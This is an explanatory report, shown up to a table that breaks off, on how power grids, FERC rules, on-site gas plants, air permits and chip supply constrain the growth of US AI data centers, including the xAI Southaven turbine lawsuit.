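A grid built to meet peak demand has spare capacity in nearly every other hour. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University measured this spare capacity in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), using hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 grid areas that cover about 95% of US peak demand. They added a constant new load to each area and assumed that the new users would cut back whenever total demand would otherwise exceed the highest summer or winter peak on record. They then increased the new load until these cuts reached a chosen share of the energy the new users could have consumed in a year.

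For example, suppose a grid has a record peak of 100 GW and a company adds 10 GW of data centers. Existing demand exceeds 90 GW in only 60 hours of the year, by 3 GW on average. To keep total demand within the record peak, the data centers have to cut their use by 60 × 3 = 180 GWh a year. That is about 0.2% of the 10 × 8,760 = 87,600 GWh they would use if they ran constantly.

Norris and colleagues found that the real grids could take on 76 GW of new load if it gave up 0.25% of its annual electricity use, 98 GW at 0.5% and 126 GW at 1%. At the 0.25% level, the average cut lasted 1.7 hours. In nearly 90% of the affected hours, the new users could keep at least half their power.

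Accepting some power cuts in exchange for an earlier connection looks like a very good trade for a company that would otherwise wait. A cut of 0.25% means about 22 hours a year without power. Waiting one more year for a firm connection means 8,760 hours without power, as many as in 400 years of such cuts.

Small demonstrations suggest that AI data centers can temporarily cut their power use. In 2025 the startup Emerald AI, working with Oracle, Nvidia and a local utility, reduced the power use of a 256-chip AI cluster in Phoenix by 25% for three hours while keeping its jobs within agreed performance limits. Google signed agreements the same year with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce machine-learning work when their grids are strained. The Phoenix test shows that the software can work, but if the chips were H100s, the whole cluster would have drawn less than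 half a megawatt, and a utility that plans to depend on a 300 MW reduction will want evidence at that scale.

On June 5, 2026, FERC approved an SPP service that delivers power when the grid has room and lets SPP cut the customer off when it does not. A data center can use it to start earlier, with weaker rights to power, while it arranges dedicated generation or waits for grid upgrades. The service lasts at most seven years, which gives customers a reason to obtain a firm supply eventually.

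The Duke result has several limits. The method treats each grid area as a single pool, so it can't show whether the lines and substation near a particular site have room. It also uses past peaks to estimate what a grid can serve, but plants close, and many of the rest shut down for maintenance in spring and autumn, when the new data centers would be drawing full power. Other new customers will also compete for the same headroom. For PJM, Norris and colleagues found about 18 GW of headroom at cuts of 0.5%, well below the 30 GW of data center growth that PJM expects by 2030.

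Operators also need to be sure that the cuts will happen. If a planner leaves out a transformer because a customer has promised to reduce its load, the grid will be overloaded when the customer breaks that promise. Unplanned cuts are a risk too. When a brief disturbance makes many data centers switch to backup power at once, the sudden loss of demand can destabilize the grid. PJM has proposed rules that would require data centers to stay connected through such disturbances.

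For companies that accept non-firm power, the main uncertainty is how often their supply will be cut. A heat wave that strains several neighboring grids at once could leave a company with nowhere to move its inference. A developer with many regions to choose from can accept non-firm power more easily than a cloud company with a single campus.

### What FERC and the grid operators are changing

On October 23, 2025, the Energy Department asked FERC to write rules for connecting large loads to the transmission system. According to the National Law Review, the request proposed that FERC take jurisdiction over all such connections to the transmission facilities it regulates, which would have moved authority away from the states. The request also proposed studying data centers together with new power plants.

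On June 18, 2026, FERC issued separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates. It decided against a single national rule because it thought one would be too inefficient, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026). In its order to PJM, FERC preliminarily found that PJM's tariff, the legal document that sets its prices and terms, appeared unjust and unreasonable. The tariff had no study rules specifically for large loads. FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial user of at least 50 MW at one site, connected at more than 69,000 volts and not sharing a connection with a power plant.

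The orders gave each operator 60 days to defend its rules or propose better ones, though operators could ask for an extension until mid-November. The operators had to address five subjects: how to study requests, how to stop costs from shifting to other customers, how to treat data centers built beside power plants, what to offer flexible users, and how to study plants that serve a nearby load. Bloomberg Law's *US Acts to Accelerate Power Grid Hook-Ups for AI Data Centers* (2026) reported that the aim was to handle requests within 90 days. SPP already had a 90-day process, which FERC held up as an example.

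Operators also have to consider alternative transmission technologies or explain why they won't use them, according to the law firm White & Case. These include sensors that let a line carry more power on cool, windy days. Trabish (2026) reports in *Power system plans to meet large-load demand miss near-term solutions* that some analysts think such equipment could quickly make room for data centers and that planners have paid it too little attention.

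A dispute over PJM showed that the states' authority still matters. In August, PJM asked FERC for permission to curtail large loads that did not bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October because it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). An operator can offer earlier service to customers that agree to curtailment, but imposing it on customers that have not agreed is legally much harder.

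All six operators filed proposals between November 13 and 19. Under its Fast Energization proposal, PJM would study power plants and large loads together in one year instead of two. Applicants would get a quick first cost estimate, then have to show earlier than they do now that they have the money and are ready to build.

Studying power plants and data centers together can avoid unnecessary grid upgrades. Suppose one company wants to build a 300 MW power plant and another wants to build a 300 MW data center nearby. Separate studies may find that the plant would overload the lines leading out of the area and that the data center would overload the lines leading in. A joint study can account for the plant supplying the data center, which leaves little extra power for the lines to carry. Engineers still have to plan for the plant breaking down, so the data center needs backup power, a grid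 that can cover the loss, or an agreement to cut its power use when the plant is down.

Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, argues that the joint study would slow both new power plants and customer connections. He works for an association of corporate energy buyers, whose members need those connections, so his objection deserves some weight. If a power plant withdraws, the results could also change for the data centers studied with it.

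PJM would also offer any qualifying large load three new kinds of transmission service: an interim service while the utility builds upgrades, a firm service up to an agreed number of megawatts, and a non-firm service. Gayed reports that customers who take these services must be able to reduce their power use within five minutes of an instruction. The first failure to do so would bring a 120-day suspension, and a second would end the service. For an inference site, a 120-day suspension could do far more harm than the power cuts.

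MISO, whose grid runs from Minnesota to Louisiana, would charge a nonrefundable application fee of $250,000 and make applicants pay for upgrades even if they never built the data center. For a company applying in five places, the upgrade bill would matter much more than the fee. New England's operator would require a $50,000 fee and a $150,000 deposit under a new process starting in June 2027, according to Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026).

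The proposals also differ in when they would cut non-firm customers. Gayed gives wholesale price triggers of $25 per megawatt-hour in SPP, $100 in MISO, $200 in New York and $250 in New England. Prices above $200 usually mean the grid is under strain, so cuts in New York and New England might be fairly rare. But wholesale power often costs $25 on an ordinary day, so if SPP applies that trigger as Gayed describes it, non-firm customers there could lose power much more often than the Duke study assumes.

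MISO has separately proposed a 120-day study for loads above 200 MW that come with new generation in the same zone (Howland 2026, *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process*). Critics, including some states, say the proposal lacks protection for other customers and favors utilities that own both power plants and wires over independent generators (Howland 2026, *Clean energy groups, states oppose MISO's large load-generation study plan*). If it does favor those utilities, it would increase their leverage, because a data center in a hurry would have good reason to buy from them.

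The federal orders bind only the six regional operators, so they do not apply to ERCOT or much of the Southeast. Texas approved its own initial process for large loads in 2026.

PJM has asked FERC to rule within 120 days, by mid-March 2027. If FERC approves the plan and the studies finish on time, the 54-month wait in the earlier example would fall only to 42 months, because the transformer would still take just as long to arrive. The interim service could save more time where the missing equipment is elsewhere on the grid and the site's own substation is ready. The data center could then start running years earlier, as long as it could cut its power use within five minutes whenever PJM told it to.

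## Generating electricity on site instead of waiting for the grid

A company that can't wait years for a grid connection can build its own power plant beside the data center, usually one that burns natural gas. Engineers call this behind-the-meter power, because the plant is on the customer's side of the utility's meter. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) reports that large AI clusters ran on grid power at the end of 2025, with xAI the main exception. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026) reports that nine months later every major AI developer and hyperscaler had adopted the practice. Both studies come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips, data centers and their power supply.

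### Four ways to combine a data center, a power plant and the grid

| Arrangement | What normally powers the data center | What the grid connection does |
|---|---|---|
| Grid-supplied | The grid | Provides the main supply, with on-site generators as backup |
| Grid-parallel | The grid and an on-site plant | Supplies power up to an agreed limit |
| Export-only | An on-site plant | Takes the plant's surplus but does not supply the data center |
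| Off-grid | An on-site plant | There is no connection |

A grid-parallel site depends on its own plant for whatever the grid connection can't carry:

power the plant must supply = data center's demand − import limit

A 1,000 MW data center that can import at most 250 MW from the grid needs at least 750 MW from its own plant when running at full load. If the plant fails then, the data center has to cut its use by 750 MW or find another source. The benefit is that its operator can ask the utility for a connection a quarter of the size it would need without the plant.

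Any connection to the grid also brings obligations. In May 2026 Texas regulators approved an arrangement between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data center in Freestone County. ERCOT says it can call on the plants in an emergency under the two such arrangements approved by then. Within 30 minutes of ERCOT's instruction, the data center must cut its use or switch to backup power, and the plant must return its full output to the grid.

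Many companies run a new data center on its own generators until the utility connects it to the grid, then keep the generators as backup. xAI did this at Colossus 1 in Memphis. At Abilene, Texas, the site builder Crusoe installed ten turbines totaling 360 MW for OpenAI's campus. This arrangement suits training at first, because a training run can tolerate interruptions, and the company can move inference to the site once the grid makes the supply more reliable. Other sites may never connect. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026) reports that Meta designed its Ohio campus to stay off the PJM grid permanently.

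### Turbines, engines, fuel cells and solar

A gas turbine burns gas in compressed air and uses the hot exhaust to spin a generator. The small turbines popular with data centers are either adapted jet engines or machines designed for industry. Reciprocating engines use pistons, like car engines, though one 11 MW model is about 14 meters long. Fuel cells get electricity from a chemical reaction between natural gas and oxygen, without burning the gas. The figures below are from December 2025, when prices and waiting times were rising.

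| Technology | Cost per kilowatt | Time to get power | Share of the fuel's energy turned into electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbine | $1,500–2,000 | 12–36 months for delivery, then a few weeks | About 33–40% |
| Reciprocating engine | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months in all, including up to 10 months to install large models | Higher than a turbine's at partial load |
| Fuel cell | $3,000–4,000 | Weeks to install after delivery | About 49–57% |

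Utilities prefer large combined-cycle plants, which use a turbine's hot exhaust to make steam and drive a second turbine. These plants convert more than 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity, but they take about two years to build after the turbine arrives. A small turbine at 35% efficiency burns 1.7 times as much gas for the same output. Companies accept the extra fuel cost for an earlier start, and Pandey and colleagues observed that the supplier with the earliest date usually wins the order. A plant for Meta in Ohio combines 15 turbines and 15 engines from three manufacturers to supply 200 MW, which suggests the builder took whatever equipment was available in time.

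Solar panels with batteries need no fuel, pipeline or permit for burning gas. Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a small data center in Nevada this way since June 2025, with 12 MW of panels, 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries and the grid as backup. Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over seven months. A gigawatt site would be far harder to supply. If panels produce a quarter of their rated output on average, a site drawing a constant 1 GW needs 4 GW of panels, plus 14,000 megawatt-hours of storage to run through 14 hours of darkness. That is more than 200 times the capacity of the Nevada site's batteries, and cloudy weeks would require more.

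### Why accepting less uptime makes off-grid sites affordable

Data centers traditionally aimed to have power 99.999% of the time ("five nines"), or all but five minutes a year. The American grid averages about 99.93%, which leaves six hours a year without power. On-site batteries and generators cover most of those hours. An off-grid data center can't draw on the grid's thousands of power plants when its own equipment fails, so it has to buy spare generators.

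Take a 200 MW data center with 30 MW turbines. It needs seven turbines running at about 95% of full output. Suppose each one is available 95% of the time and they fail independently. The chance that at least seven are working is then:

- 99.2% with nine turbines
- 99.9% with ten
- 99.99% with eleven

Each extra turbine costs $51–60 million, at $1,700–2,000 per kilowatt, and adds about one nine of reliability. Going from two nines (99%) to four (99.99%) therefore adds more than $100 million to the cost of this site.

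The real difference is larger because some failures, such as a gas pipeline outage, stop every turbine at once, including the spares. A company that wants 99.99% or 99.999% availability therefore also needs a second pipeline, stored fuel or separate backup generators. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that backup generators cost about $1 million per megawatt, or $1 billion for a gigawatt site.

AI developers and some hyperscalers reportedly now accept lower uptime for inference as well as training. Many of the AI data centers that Meta builds for itself have no backup generators and aim for only 99% uptime ("two nines"), which allows about 88 hours of failure a year. Much of that failure could be partial. If only six turbines work in the example above, the site still has 180 MW, and the operator can cap the chips' power or postpone less urgent jobs.

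Accepting lower uptime also makes grid power cheaper. Microsoft chose a site in Atlanta with an unusually reliable grid connection and left out on-site generation and backup batteries for its AI chips. Lower uptime standards therefore remove an old disadvantage of on-site power, but they don't make it better than a good grid connection that is available now.

### 75 GW of orders and 3 GW in operation

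By September 2026 SemiAnalysis had counted 75 GW of firm orders for on-site generating equipment for AI, including about 20 GW placed between April and June. It expected on-site plants to power only about 3 GW of operating computing capacity in the United States by the end of the year.

The 75 GW is generating equipment, while the 3 GW is IT power, which leaves out cooling and spare generators. At OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, VoltaGrid is installing 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of IT power. At that ratio, 3 GW of IT power needs about 5 GW of equipment, so the orders are about 15 times the equipment now running, not 25 times. Some of the ordered equipment may be for other countries.

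Much of the gap comes from timing. Equipment usually takes one to three years to arrive, so few of the machines ordered in the spring of 2026 could have been running by December. The gap therefore doesn't show whether most of the orders will succeed. A company with a firm order may still lack a permit, a pipeline or a tenant, and some projects have already failed, leaving their turbines for sale. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs has predicted that only 50–60% of planned data center capacity of all kinds will come online. If that share applied here, the 75 GW of equipment would support 23–28 GW of computing instead of 46 GW.

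SemiAnalysis sells its order data to subscribers and was an early advocate of on-site power, so outside evidence is valuable. Court documents provide some for xAI's plant in Southaven, Mississippi, where aerial photographs and emails to the state regulator confirm 27 turbines with a combined 495 MW by early 2026. Later filings put the number at 57. If the newer turbines are of similar size, the plant has about 1 GW, a fifth of the 5 GW that SemiAnalysis's operating figure implies. This makes 3 GW of operating capacity plausible, but it can't confirm the 75 GW of orders.

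SemiAnalysis expects on-site plants to power well over half of new American data centers from 2028. The actual share will depend on how many projects get from an order to a running plant.

### Financing

During the rush for grid connections, a builder could prepare a credible gigawatt site for a few million dollars, but an off-grid plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Lenders want a long-term customer contract before they provide that money. The customer wants a credible start date before it signs, and the builder can't offer one until it has paid deposits on the equipment.

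xAI avoided this problem by building its own plant, probably with its shareholders' money. Other companies turn to firms such as VoltaGrid, which own and operate the generators and sell the electricity under long-term contracts. Some hyperscalers sign one contract for the building and another for the power, and if either is late, they may have to pay for the other while it stands idle.

### How emissions decide which permit a plant needs

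American air permits depend on a plant's potential to emit, the pollution it would produce if it ran at full power all year. The pollutants that matter most for gas plants are carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog. Federal rules set most of the limits, and states usually issue the permits.

| Type of plant | Permit | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Portable engine on site for less than 12 months | No permit as a stationary source | Under federal rules, large turbines do not qualify |
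| Emissions below the major-source limits | Minor-source permit | State or county approval and at least 30 days of public comment |
| At least 250 tons a year of any pollutant, or 100 tons for a combined-cycle plant | Major-source permit | Best available pollution controls, air-quality modeling and public comment |
| Above 10–100 tons a year in an area that fails federal air standards | Stricter major-source permit | Lowest achievable emissions, plus larger cuts from other polluters in the area |
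| At least 100 tons a year | Operating permit, in addition to any of the construction permits | Monitoring, reporting and fees |

Even clean plants reach these limits at the scale of AI data centers. Suppose a plant has good pollution controls and emits 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour. At 250 MW, it would emit

250,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.1 g = 219 million grams,

or about 241 tons a year. The plant would reach the 250-ton limit at 259 MW. In Dallas and Houston, where the air is worse and the limit is 25 tons, it would need the stricter permit at just 26 MW.

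Regulators must by law decide on a major-source permit within a year of a complete application, but preparing the application also takes time. Many companies therefore try to stay below the limit by accepting a legal cap on fuel or operating hours. This can go wrong, as it did at Oracle's Project Jupiter, a data center campus for OpenAI in New Mexico. In November 2025 its builder applied for permits for two separate gas plants, each with proposed emissions just below 250 tons. One could emit 521 tons of nitrogen oxides, and the builder asked to cap it at 248.9. State officials said they could not enforce limits so close to the threshold, and the builder lowered both caps to 245 tons. It withdrew the applications in April 2026, after about 7,155 public comments and plans for a hearing.

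The builder then switched to fuel cells, which cut the expected nitrogen oxide emissions to about 37 tons a year, below the threshold. The project still did not get a permit. In August the New Mexico Supreme Court paused the permit proceedings, and in September it refused to lift the pause.

States differ greatly in how quickly they approve plants. In Texas, the applicant for a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant paid a $900 fee and received a permit in 26 days. Such a permit is weak evidence that anyone will build the plant, because the applicant doesn't have to show that it has money, equipment or a customer.

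### Gas, equipment and workers

The United States has plenty of natural gas, but a power plant also needs enough reserved pipeline capacity to deliver it. Gas companies sell firm service, which guarantees a daily quantity, and interruptible service, which they can cut when the pipeline is full. The builder of the Nexus Hubbard campus has contracted enough gas for about 750 MW of engines, while its pending air permit would cover 5,230 MW. Unless more gas contracts follow, most of the proposed capacity is speculative.

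Gas pipelines can take as long to build as the power plants they supply. Project Jupiter's pipeline still had no approved route when it missed its August 2026 deadline, and Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and the full supply in mid-2028. Building is easier in Texas, where a pipeline that stays within the state needs approval from one state commission, and some companies build their own lines. But a company building a private line can't force landowners to sell, so one unwilling landowner can make it change the route.

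Three manufacturers dominate the market for large turbines: GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power. By September 2026, new customers faced delivery dates after 2030. In one resale, a buyer paid 16% above the original price for an earlier slot, or 46% including other costs. The manufacturers have expanded cautiously because of earlier crashes. GE shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001, and then orders collapsed. The manufacturers also depend on four Western firms for blades that can survive extreme heat, and the blades contain metals such as yttrium, whose export China controls.

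Reciprocating engines need fewer exotic metals, and their manufacturers are expanding faster. INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, plans to raise its yearly production capacity from 3.5 GW in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. The number of manufacturers with large data center orders for on-site power rose from 12 to 22 in less than a year. Any on-site generator also needs transformers and switchgear, so a shortage of either can delay an off-grid site as well as a grid connection.

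The type of plant also determines which workers a company needs. Combined-cycle plants require boilermakers, and the United States has only about 10,200 of them. Engines require a lot of maintenance, as well as electricians, whom the data center also needs. A 2 GW plant could have 500 engines. If each needed minor service every 2,000 hours, crews would service about 40 engines a week. Fuel cells need the fewest scarce workers, but no one has yet run them at gigawatt scale.

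### Running without a grid

On a large grid, thousands of heavy spinning generators resist sudden changes in frequency, a property called inertia. An off-grid plant has only its own machines to absorb the rapid swings in an AI data center's load. At Colossus 1, the load jumped by 10–20 MW several times a second, which strained the turbines' shafts, and xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to smooth the load. Load swings can also increase pollution, because modern turbines burn cleanly only above about half of their rated output. A sudden drop in demand can push them outside the operating conditions their permit is based on.

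Circuit breakers detect a short circuit by the surge of current it causes. Turbines and engines can deliver five to ten times their normal current into a short circuit, but the electronics that connect batteries, solar panels and fuel cells limit them to about 1.2 to 2 times. At a site that relies only on those sources, ordinary breakers may fail to detect a short circuit. Operators can add synchronous condensers, large spinning machines that supply extra current and inertia but generate no power. Project Jupiter's fuel cells might also need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, which release stored energy very quickly. The largest existing supercapacitor installation is 58 MW.

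### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

xAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis in about four months in 2024. It rented truck-mounted turbines and engines, which also spared it the wait for new equipment. Shelby County, Tennessee, permitted the turbines, but the civil rights organization NAACP alleges that xAI had first run turbines there without a permit.

xAI put the data center and the power plant for Colossus 2 in different states. The data center is in Memphis, Tennessee, a few hundred meters from the Mississippi border. In July 2025 an xAI affiliate bought a former power company site across the border in Southaven, which made the plant's air permit Mississippi's decision.

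On July 25, 2025, an xAI executive emailed Mississippi's environmental regulator about its plan to install turbines, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026). The regulator replied four days later that the turbines needed no permit because they were on trailers and would each stay for less than a year. Three turbines were on site by August 1, 18 by the end of October, and 27 by early January. xAI had installed almost 500 MW in about five months, while a new grid connection can take four years or more.

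On March 10, 2026, Mississippi's Permit Board unanimously approved xAI's permanent 1.2 GW plant in Southaven, which will have 41 turbines. xAI said in its application that the plant could emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases and 1,300 tons of other pollutants a year, as Floodlight reported in *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. Hundreds of people had attended a hearing in February to oppose the project. The NAACP (2026) and two other groups appealed the permit in April.

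That month the NAACP also sued xAI in federal court over the turbines already on site. The NAACP estimated that the first 27 turbines could emit 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, almost seven times the major-source limit. xAI estimates that the permanent plant would emit less than that, although it would be more than twice as large. If both estimates are right, the pollution controls in the permit would greatly reduce emissions.

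The central legal question is whether a turbine on a trailer is a mobile source, like a truck, or a stationary one, like a power plant. xAI argued that the trailers made the turbines mobile and that it had relied on the state's advice. The NAACP pointed to federal rules that treat a turbine as stationary, even if a vehicle carries it to the site, unless it moves while running. It also noted that xAI had put the turbines on concrete pads and built three-story exhaust stacks for some of them.

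xAI kept adding turbines and had 57 by June, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The Justice Department, Mississippi's governor and the Pentagon's chief AI officer all asked the court to dismiss the case. In October xAI told an appeals court that the American military relied on its Grok model for targeting in an ongoing conflict, as Bot Mutiny reported in *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). The Justice Department also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government could end the suit, according to Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*.

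On October 19, Judge Debra Brown refused the government's attempt to end the case. On October 30, she ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources and that Mississippi's advice did not bind the court, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). The ruling let the suit continue but did not require xAI to shut down the turbines or pay penalties.

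Penalties alone might not deter xAI. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation, or $45 million a year for one continuous violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines separately, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion a year, which is probably more than the turbines cost. An order to stop running the turbines, which the NAACP has requested, would be a much greater threat because Colossus 2 depends on their power. But the ruling on the exemption came 15 months after the first turbines arrived, and xAI had used the power in the meantime.

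### Who can still stop an off-grid data center

An off-grid plant takes away a utility's ability to make a company wait. It also gives the company more control over the schedule, because utilities often pay no penalty when they deliver power late, while private power suppliers usually do. But the company then depends on more parties, which have leverage at different times.

Equipment makers have the most leverage before delivery. The resale price of turbine slots shows that buyers will pay heavily to avoid a delay, but the growing number of engine makers gives them an alternative. Gas producers have little leverage because there are many of them. A pipeline company has more, because a plant usually has one main pipeline and can't move, though a firm contract restricts what the company can do until it expires. A company that buys power from a firm such as VoltaGrid has in effect chosen a new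 utility, whose obligations come from a contract rather than a state commission.

Air regulators can stop a plant, but a company that has not yet chosen a site can take its project to another state, as xAI did by crossing a border a few hundred meters away. This weakens each state's leverage before construction. Once the plant is built, the company can't leave, and the Southaven case shows that a friendly state can't fully protect it. Federal pollution limits apply in every state, and private groups can sue to enforce them even when the state and federal governments both side with the company.

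A developer or hyperscaler that can afford $5 billion per gigawatt for on-site power has an alternative to the grid, so the utility has less power to demand money or conditions for an early connection. A small cloud company that can't raise that money, or find a supplier willing to build the plant for it, still has to wait for the grid.

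## Whether electricity or chips limit AI more tightly

A company that gets electricity without relying on the grid still needs chips, and money to pay for both. During 2026, companies reported shortages of chips and of powered buildings, and sometimes the same company reported both in the same month. More electricity would have increased AI output only where companies already had chips they couldn't power.

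### Four tests for a binding constraint

| Test | Sign that power is the limit | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Idle stock | Chips sit in storage because no site can power them | Companies also stockpile things they fear will run out |
| Price of one more unit | Buyers pay a large premium for power but not for chips | Rental prices cover the chip, the building and the power together |
| Lead time | Power takes longer to add than chips | A long wait does no harm to a company that ordered early |
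| Company statements | Executives say that a lack of power stops them from serving customers | Executives may prefer to blame something outside their control |

Checking whether a company has idle chips or unused power is the most direct way to tell what limits it. Prices are more useful for judging the whole industry, because one company may have spare chips while another has spare power. If the industry had more chips than it could power, nobody would pay a premium for another chip.

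### Chips waiting for power at Microsoft and Amazon

In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the BG2 podcast that his problem was "not a supply issue of chips" but a lack of "warm shells to plug into", according to Tom's Hardware. A warm shell is an empty data center building that already has power and the other services that servers need. The remark is good evidence that Microsoft had chips it couldn't use, but weaker evidence that electricity was the reason, because a building can be late even when the utility is on time. Nadella didn't say how many chips were affected, and he made the remark while dismissing worries about a glut of computing.

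In October 2026 Business Insider reported on internal Amazon emails and a recording of a staff meeting. Amazon was keeping racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips in warehouses because some of its American data centers didn't have enough power to switch on more of them, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026). The company expected to receive about $5 billion worth of the racks in August and about $3 billion worth each month after that. One team complained that it had no clear forecast for installing them. The emails are better evidence than a podcast interview because employees wrote them for colleagues, not for investors or regulators.

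SecurityDog (2026) reported in *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* that an Amazon spokesperson called storing finished racks "best business practice" and denied that the company as a whole lacked a workable plan for installing them.

The emails give the value of the racks Amazon expected to receive but not how many were idle. Assuming each rack costs $4 million, the $11 billion worth expected from August through October would be 2,750 racks. At 130 kW each, they would need about 360 MW. Even if all of them were in a warehouse, the shortfall would be under 3% of the 13.9 GW of data centers Amazon has in operation. TechSpot describes "dark GPUs" as a growing problem across the industry, but its figures all come from Amazon.

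Amazon used to take ownership of racks only when they reached a data center finished. Under a new process called Early Rack Receipt, it pays for them sooner because it fears that the scarce hardware would otherwise go to someone else. The racks in the warehouse are therefore evidence of both a power shortage at some sites and a chip shortage in the market.

The power shortage still looks real. Chips cost roughly ten times as much as the power to run them, so a company that could choose would keep spare power rather than spare chips. 龙玥 reports in *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰* that Amazon's cloud division has an internal dashboard called "Secured Power at Risk". It tracks transmission bottlenecks, requests to reduce power use, and contract terms under which Amazon could lose its grid allocation if a project misses a deadline. Amazon would have little need for such a dashboard if utilities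 reliably delivered the power they had promised.

Lead times help explain why the chips arrived first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that the company invests in buildings about two years ahead but buys servers and network equipment only months ahead, according to 凤凰网's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求* (2026). Power can take longer than either. Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise a data center 500 MW for 2027, then delay it to 2029 because transformers or breakers are unavailable. A company that ordered servers for the original date would have to store them, sell them or find another site.

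People also blame electricity for delays that have other causes. Prasad Kalyanaraman, who runs Amazon's AI infrastructure, told staff that plumbers and electricians were so scarce in West Texas that Amazon was paying to build housing for them. When an executive says a company is short of power, the company may lack a substation, a cooling system or a construction crew.

### Shortages of chips and memory

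Other evidence from 2026 suggests that chips are the tighter limit. In April even Nvidia's researchers couldn't get enough of them, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Even Nvidia’s own research teams can’t get enough GPUs*. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because Nvidia may limit its researchers' supply to have more chips to sell. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity during the year, and its customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

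An AI chip also needs stacks of fast memory beside the processor. In July, Amazon raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from about $200 billion to $220 billion. Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q2 Earnings*, attributes the extra $20 billion to higher prices for memory and other components. If higher prices explain the whole increase, Amazon was willing to pay about a tenth more for the same capacity, which suggests it didn't have more capacity than it needed.

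Memory matters especially for inference because the chips constantly re-read the model's weights, but whether memory speed or arithmetic limits them depends on the kind of work. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 Nvidia chips serving Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. A job takes roughly as long as the rack needs for arithmetic or for moving data in and out of memory, whichever is longer. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, memory speed is the limit until about 870 users share the rack, and arithmetic is the limit above that. With 25,000-token prompts, the changeover comes at about 130 users.

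Epoch AI then estimated how much all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce:

| Length of prompt | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

One analysis put demand at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second, growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve it grows 3.4-fold. The ratio of demand to capacity therefore rises 2.9-fold each year. For 25,000-token prompts, demand would exceed capacity in about five months on the high estimate and in a little over three years on the low one. For 128,000-token prompts, which are typical of long agent jobs, capacity may already have been too low.

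These demand figures are rough because they rest partly on token counts from Google and partly on the assumption that software engineers everywhere will use AI as heavily as those at Meta or Apple. But the supply estimate already includes every chip sold, whether or not it is running. If demand outgrows that supply, connecting the idle chips won't close the gap, and the world will need more chips as well as more power.

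Rental prices confirm that computing is scarce, but they don't show whether chips or electricity is in short supply. In October a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, rented for $6.01 an hour outside the largest clouds, up 40% from January and close to the record of $6.11 set in March. Customers were renting chips that were already installed and powered, so a shortage of either chips or electricity would raise the price.

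The continued use of old chips is more informative. Nvidia's A100 dates from 2020, and 龙玥 quotes a Goldman Sachs trader who says it still rents for a good price. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, the trend Epoch AI reports, a chip five years newer does about five times as much work per watt. If power were the only scarce input, owners would be replacing their A100s to free electricity for better chips. Some can't, because older buildings often lack the liquid cooling that new racks need and because customers have contracts for the old machines. Still, the A100's value suggests that new chips were not easy to get.

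Amazon said that its committed capacity was largely sold out through 2027 and that customers had already taken part of its 2028 capacity, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). Some customers also reported trouble renting ordinary servers, which contain no AI chips. Those reports are anecdotal, but they suggest that part of the shortage was in things all servers need, such as memory and powered buildings.

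Company statements about what limits AI should be treated with some skepticism. Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, described a steep rise in mentions of power and energy on the earnings calls of large American companies in 2025. The host of its podcast *Catalyst* called power a real bottleneck but warned that it could become a "comfortable scapegoat". Amazon has told customers and investors that it lacks capacity, which could mean a shortage of power, chips or something else.

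### Why the limits take turns

A data center uses chips and power in nearly fixed proportions. Chips can arrive every month, but power tends to come in large steps, when a substation or an on-site plant starts up. Suppose a company receives enough chips each quarter to use another 90 MW, and its site gets 150 MW at the start of the year and another 200 MW in the summer.

| Quarter | Power that the delivered chips need | Power available | Power used | Limit |
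|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 MW | 150 MW | 100 MW | Chips |
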